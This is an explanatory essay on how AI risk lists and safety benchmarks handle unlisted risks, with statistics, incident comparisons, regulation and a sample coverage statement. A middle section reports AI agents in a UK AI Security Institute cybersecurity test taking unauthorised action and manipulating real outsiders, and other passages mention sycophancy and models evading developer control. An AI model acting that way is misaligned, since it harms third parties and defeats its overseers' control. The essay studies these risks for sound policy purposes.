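Software testers have used this reasoning in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs, to judge whether more testing is likely to reveal anything new. It can also suit tests of language models, because a team can make thousands of attempts and record every failure.

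The 6% is the chance of finding a new type, not the number of types missing. It could reflect one fairly common type that the team missed by chance or a thousand very rare ones, and it doesn't measure how harmful they are. It also applies only if the team keeps testing the same way. The simple formula assumes a steady random series of tests, so it can mislead when an automated method, such as Rainbow Teaming, chooses each new prompt based on earlier results.

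### Why the methods fail on risk lists

Both methods need independent findings, but risk lists borrow heavily from one another. The MIT taxonomy, for instance, began as a revision of an earlier one. Copying is even more common in the documents developers write. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined model cards, the descriptions that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of 64,116 cards with a risk section, 96% had one that duplicated another card's. In 52,983 cases, the developer had left the template's request for risk details in place.

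Copying can make a Good-Turing estimate unreliable. If someone duplicated every document in a collection, no risk would appear exactly once, and the estimated chance of finding a new one would fall to zero, even though the copies added no information about AI.

Risk lists also have no fixed unit to count. The next mention of AI risk would probably count as a new risk when compared with the 107 raw labels from *The AI Risk Observatory*, but probably not when compared with the eight merged themes. Two red teams can agree beforehand on what makes two failures the same type, but published risk lists were written without such an agreement.

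The lists are not random samples of risks either. An OWASP list and a list of harms to workers might barely overlap because they serve different purposes, and capture-recapture would then give a high estimate of undiscovered risks even if few existed. The number of AI risks can also grow between counts, unlike the number of fish in a closed lake, as systems gain new abilities and people find new uses for them.

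### What do recorded incidents add?

Comparing a risk list with real events is a way to check it without relying on anyone's imagination. Rao and colleagues compared 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, 967 entries in an early version of the MIT repository, and 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI failures and harms. They sorted all three sets into the seven MIT domains.

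| Domain | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Discrimination and toxicity, and AI safety failures, combined | 81% | About 40% | 51% |

The 40% in the last row is what remains after subtracting the repository's other five shares.

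Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence that developers overlook malicious use is strong, since 22% is more than five times 4%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. For researchers, the gap is only five percentage points, and part of it may come from the labelling, because people sorted the MIT entries while the language model GPT-4o sorted the incidents. In a check on the MIT entries, GPT-4o's disagreements with the human coders most often involved entries it had placed under malicious use. Rao and colleagues say many of these entries could fit either category.

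"Overlook" here means giving a subject a smaller share than it has among incidents, not omitting it. The MIT taxonomy does have a subdomain for fraud and targeted manipulation. The comparison could not have revealed an entirely new kind of risk, because GPT-4o had to fit the incidents into existing categories.

A study can instead look for incidents that a risk list doesn't cover. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, drew up categories of risk to children from five expert guides, then searched two incident databases for anything the guides had missed. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fit categories the experts had already named. Kong attributes this to how extreme the reported cases are. Broad categories such as "harmful content" and "mental health" would also cover most unexpected incidents. But incidents do sometimes reveal missing categories, as when La Malfa and colleagues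 had to add geopolitical and security risks to their workplace taxonomy.

News coverage also distorts the record. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. An incident database built from news reports could contain many deepfake scams and few cases of workers slowly losing their skills.

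A risk does not appear in incident records until something happens. A disaster with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 95% chance of being absent from five years of perfect records. Slow harms may be under way long before anyone connects them to AI, which is why Rao and colleagues defend researchers' attention to social and environmental risks that rarely appear among incidents. Slovic and colleagues cite a similar problem among flood plain residents, who tended to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about.

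### A test case: harm caused by safety testing

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test at the institute in July 2026. The main risk lists covered this kind of behaviour but had no category for safety testing as a source of it.

Someone sorting the incident afterwards could place it under cyber offence or loss of control in the EU code, under the MIT taxonomy's subdomains for cyberattacks or for AI systems pursuing their own goals, or under excessive agency in OWASP's list for language model applications. But none of these lists has a category for harm to outsiders from a safety test, nor is there one among NIST's twelve areas or AILuminate's twelve hazards. One of the MIT repository's 1,725 entries might describe such harm, but a coverage score based on the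 taxonomy's 24 subdomains would not show whether anyone had considered it.

The missing source matters because a developer could mark cyber offence as covered by running a test much like the one that went wrong. That mark would mean that someone had measured a model's ability to attack other systems, even if no one had protected outsiders during the test.

Adding a new category might not have prevented the incident. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that the agents' actions were "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It also said it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to behave as people intend, needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. The testers had therefore wrongly assumed that the training was a sufficient safeguard without those instructions. Listing "harm from testing" as a risk would have led them to examine that assumption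 only if someone had then asked how the harm might occur.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI was not aware of any real-world harm, so a register limited to actual harm would have left the incident out. Matching the incident to a category is also much easier now that it has happened, so a fairer test of the lists would have been to give them to people planning cybersecurity tests in June 2026 and see how many thought of the danger to outsiders.

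## How should unlisted risks be reported?

A safety report can list the known risks it leaves out, but for risks that nobody has identified, it can only describe how its writers looked for them. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 (34%) state which risks they don't cover, and only two include a search for unforeseen risks.

### Omitted, unmeasured and unidentified risks

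An omitted risk is one that appears on some other published list but not on the one in use. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, points out that experts still disagree about what the risks of AI are. Every list therefore omits something. For example, two parliamentary committees published reports on AI nine weeks apart in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) opens with misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks, though it also proposes a framework of digital rights. A developer who built a list from the opening pages of one report would omit most of the risks in the other.

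Omitted risks are the easiest to report because somebody has already named them. The report can give each one, the list it came from and the reason for leaving it out. Some reasons are better than others. A company has a good reason not to test a text-only chatbot for fake nude images, but running out of time is not a good reason to leave out a risk.

An unmeasured risk is on the list, but nobody knows how to test for it, or the company lacks the access or money to do so. It becomes unlisted if the company drops it from the total to raise its coverage percentage. An honest report keeps the risk in the total, explains why it wasn't tested, and gives whatever weaker evidence exists, such as customer complaints or an expert's opinion.

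Nobody can name or count unidentified risks, but a report can state who looked for them, for how long and with what access, what they found, and why they stopped. Where testers have recorded many comparable failures, it can add a statistical estimate of how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. It can also describe protections that don't depend on predicting the harm, such as a way to switch the system off quickly.

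*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many companies have no search for unlisted risks to describe. The paper also warns that an area with few entries in its own list of unsolved problems may be one that researchers understand too poorly to describe. Similarly, a red team that reports almost nothing about harm to children may have had no one who knew where to look.

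Unanticipated risks can become known ones. Before July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute did not anticipate how severely its test agents would act against outsiders, but a list that leaves out that danger today omits a known risk.

### What 210 benchmarks say about their gaps

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks with a matrix named after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns". The matrix classifies risks by whether safety testers are aware of them and whether anyone understands them well enough to have evidence about how they happen.

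| Group | Are testers aware of it? | Does anyone understand it? | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | Toxic language in response to standard prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | New ways around a model's safeguards | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | Harmful behaviour that emerges when AI agents interact | 2 (1%) |

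Unknown knowns are similar to omitted risks. For example, machine learning researchers have studied errors on unfamiliar data for years, but safety benchmarks rarely treat these errors as a danger.

The two benchmarks in the last row used open-ended methods. In one, researchers had language models write the test questions, which revealed unexpected tendencies such as sycophancy. In the other, several models interacted and began to follow one another.

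Two out of 210 probably understates how much exploration happens. The review searched for papers containing the word "benchmark" and a safety term, so it would miss a company that reads user complaints or hires people to probe a model freely. Benchmarks are also poor tools for finding surprises because they usually have a fixed set of questions. And the labels go out of date, since a test for sycophancy written today would count as a known known.

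The 34% that state their gaps is the more informative figure, because any benchmark's makers could do this with almost no effort. Nearly three times as many, 198 of the 210 (94%), acknowledge some kind of uncertainty, typically in a general disclaimer.

The review's first recommendation is that every benchmark should have a section on its limits, covering the types of risk it includes and excludes and its assumptions about how people will use the system. A test of attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards should say, for instance, if it leaves out manipulation over several turns of conversation. A 37-item checklist turns this and nine other recommendations into tasks. Four of the items concern known gaps:

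- state which risks the benchmark tests and how it measures each one
- record excluded risks and assumptions, such as English only or no use of tools
- acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee safety against untested risks
- compare coverage with earlier benchmarks

Other items ask how the benchmark's makers look for new risks, how outsiders can contribute, and when the list will change.

Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR-Bench 2024, which met 7 items fully, met 15 partly and missed the other 15. It therefore scores 19% if only fully met items count and 59% if partly met items count too. The benchmark did well on comparison with its predecessors, but its makers did not say what might lie outside the government and company policies they drew on or describe a method for discovering new risks.

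A red team could also report when it stopped searching, as the review does. After the first 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added no substantively new patterns, and the reviewers continued to 210 to make sure.

### What the rules require

NIST's voluntary risk management framework deals most directly with unmeasured risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to begin with the most significant risks and to document properly any that "will not – or cannot – be measured". The accompanying guidance, *Measure*, suggests recording the justification for not measuring each one, along with any metrics the organisation considered but did not use. The record of unused metrics could expose a company that swapped a hard test for an easy one. NIST's generative AI profile includes a similar action, which is reproduced on the website myctrl.tools.

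The guidance has a gap because NIST asks for a justification only for risks that the organisation identified at an earlier stage, called mapping, so a company that never thought of overreliance has nothing to justify. For unanticipated impacts, NIST asks organisations to have people and procedures for collecting feedback. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change.

The EU Code of Practice goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to look beyond the four systemic risks it specifies. They must always assess those four, and must also compile a wider list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then decide which of these are systemic for their model. The code also calls for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour.

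Signing the code is voluntary, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce that duty with fines since August 2026. Developers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and may publish only a summary, or nothing, so outsiders might never learn which other risks a developer considered and rejected.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come about in one of the ways the law names:

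- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a serious crime such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A developer could comply in full and publish nothing about discrimination or the manipulation of voters.

The United Kingdom has no comparable law. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, the first being the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee argued that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. At present, a company that leaves out a risk also decides whether the omission matters. A good coverage statement would let others see that decision, but they would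 have no agreed standard for judging it. Another gap is the lack of independent verification of safety claims, which is especially relevant to unidentified risks because an outsider can hardly tell a thorough search that found nothing from a careless one.

### How nuclear and car engineers handle incomplete lists

Engineers in older industries also approve systems whose risks they cannot list in full. Yu and colleagues note that engineers in nuclear power and aviation openly treat their risk models as incomplete and add safety factors and qualitative analysis to compensate.

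NUREG-1855 is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely a reactor is to have a serious accident and why. It separates completeness uncertainty from doubts about a model's numbers or how the model works. Completeness uncertainty arises when the model omits something that contributes to the risk, whether or not the analysts know about it.

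Analysts who know that their list omits a risk have to deal with the omission openly. Suppose an assessment covers equipment failures but leaves out earthquakes. The analysts can extend the model to include them, show that they are too rare or too weak at that site to affect the decision, or calculate an upper limit on how much earthquakes add to the total risk. They can also narrow the decision so that earthquakes no longer affect it. In each case, they write down the justification.

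A company could treat its untested AI risks in the same way. Suppose it cannot measure how often its chatbot wrongly refuses refunds. If 10,000 customers a year each ask for one refund, and no refund is above £50, customers cannot lose more than £500,000 a year in refunds. The company may decide that this is too much to leave untested, but it can now base that decision on a figure. If it has not tested the chatbot in Polish, it can offer the service only in English. Upper limits are much less useful for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because the worst case is so large.

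Analysts cannot calculate risks that nobody has thought of. To guard against such risks, US nuclear regulation relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and continued monitoring of plant performance.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, calls for an active search for unknown hazards. It covers dangers that arise when no part has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios, then improve the vehicle or restrict where it can drive. They also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long drives on public roads or randomised simulations. Before release, they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they keep monitoring vehicles afterwards.

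Engineers can set a target for this search in advance. To show that a dangerous event happens less than once in a million kilometres, they need about 3 million kilometres without one, according to the 3 ÷ *n* rule. The driving also has to resemble what customers will do, because engineers would learn little about driving in snow from 3 million kilometres in the Arizona desert.

This method works for cars because a test driver can recognise a near-collision without having predicted its cause. Some AI harms are equally obvious, such as a deleted file, but others can't be detected from any single conversation. A company could read thousands of chats without noticing that its chatbot offered slightly worse deals to one group of customers. Anyone reporting on a search for unidentified AI risks should therefore state which kinds of harm the searchers could have noticed.

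### A model coverage statement

The invented company with the customer-service chatbot has tests for six of the ten risks on its list. It could report them like this:

> The company tested its chatbot for 6 of the 10 risks (60%) on version 3 of its own list, which has no subcategories. Each test counts towards one risk, and a risk counts as covered only after 100 separate attempts. The same tests cover 6 of 24 subdomains (25%) in version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository and 3 of 10 entries (30%) on OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications. The company did not test for self-harm or manipulation (tests unfinished), overreliance (needs a user study) or electricity use (no supplier data). Two outside testers spent five days looking for unlisted harms and found one: the chatbot closed accounts by mistake. The company will add this harm to version 4 of its list. It will reopen this assessment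 after any new model, new tool or serious incident.

The scores on the other two lists come from matching each of the six tests to the risks on those lists. Each test fits a different MIT subdomain, but only the tests for data leaks, hidden instructions and false information have a clear match on the OWASP list. The company should use the same outside lists every year, so that it cannot switch to whichever list gives the best score.

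A version number shows which edition of a risk list a company used, which matters because lists change. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a new index for attacks on agents, and invited comments until December 18. A company that reported its coverage of the draft might find different categories in the final edition.

Searching for unlisted harms will lower the company's score. Once mistaken account closures join the list, coverage falls from 60% to 55% (6 of 11) and stays there until the company has a test for them. A company that had not searched would still report 60%. Readers need to see the scores on both the old list and the new one so that they don't penalize the more careful company.

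The last sentence matters because an assessment can go out of date even if the list doesn't change. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logician Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. A company still has to decide what will trigger a new assessment. The best triggers are events that outsiders could notice, such as the launch of a new model.

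The statement describes only the scope of the tests. Readers also need the results and a description of the company's controls. MIT's PRIMER standard offers a format for describing those controls.

### Would companies write such statements, and would anyone read them?

Companies might copy the same paragraph every year. Risk sections in model cards, where they exist, already nearly always duplicate another card's. Yu and colleagues have a similar worry that companies could adopt their proposed severity scales and safety margins as "compliance theater". The model statement makes copying harder because most of its sentences contain a number, a version or a reason specific to one system. If two years' statements reported the same search with the same finding, a reader could ask whether the second search took place. But a company could still follow the form and hire two testers who don't search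 thoroughly.

The form does not remove legal exposure. If a company discloses that it did not test for self-harm and a customer later comes to harm, the family's lawyers will quote the disclosure. Claiming full coverage without listing exclusions is also legally risky. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that has listed its exclusions can more easily rely on that exception. For many companies, it would still be safest to say as little as possible. Regulators could change this by requiring every company to publish the form, or by giving some legal protection to companies that disclose their gaps honestly.

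A list of untested risks might also show attackers where to start. Knowing that the invented company has not measured its electricity use helps nobody attack it. Disclosure is riskier for a developer that has not tested whether its model will help with a particular toxin, but that developer can name the broad category in public and give the details to a regulator. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as the developer describes and justifies them and keeps the unredacted version for five years. This answers the objection for most risks, but it keeps the most dangerous gaps out of public view.

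The model statement is short enough to read in a minute, unlike the 37-item checklist, which is meant for people who design benchmarks. Buyers may still not understand it. Nobody has tested it on readers, and fewer than half the people who tried Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard said they understood what its scores left out. In the experiments with the car that would not start, students mostly ignored a general warning, which suggests that naming the gaps should work better. A company could check by showing the statement to 20 customers and asking them whether anyone had tested the chatbot for self-harm.
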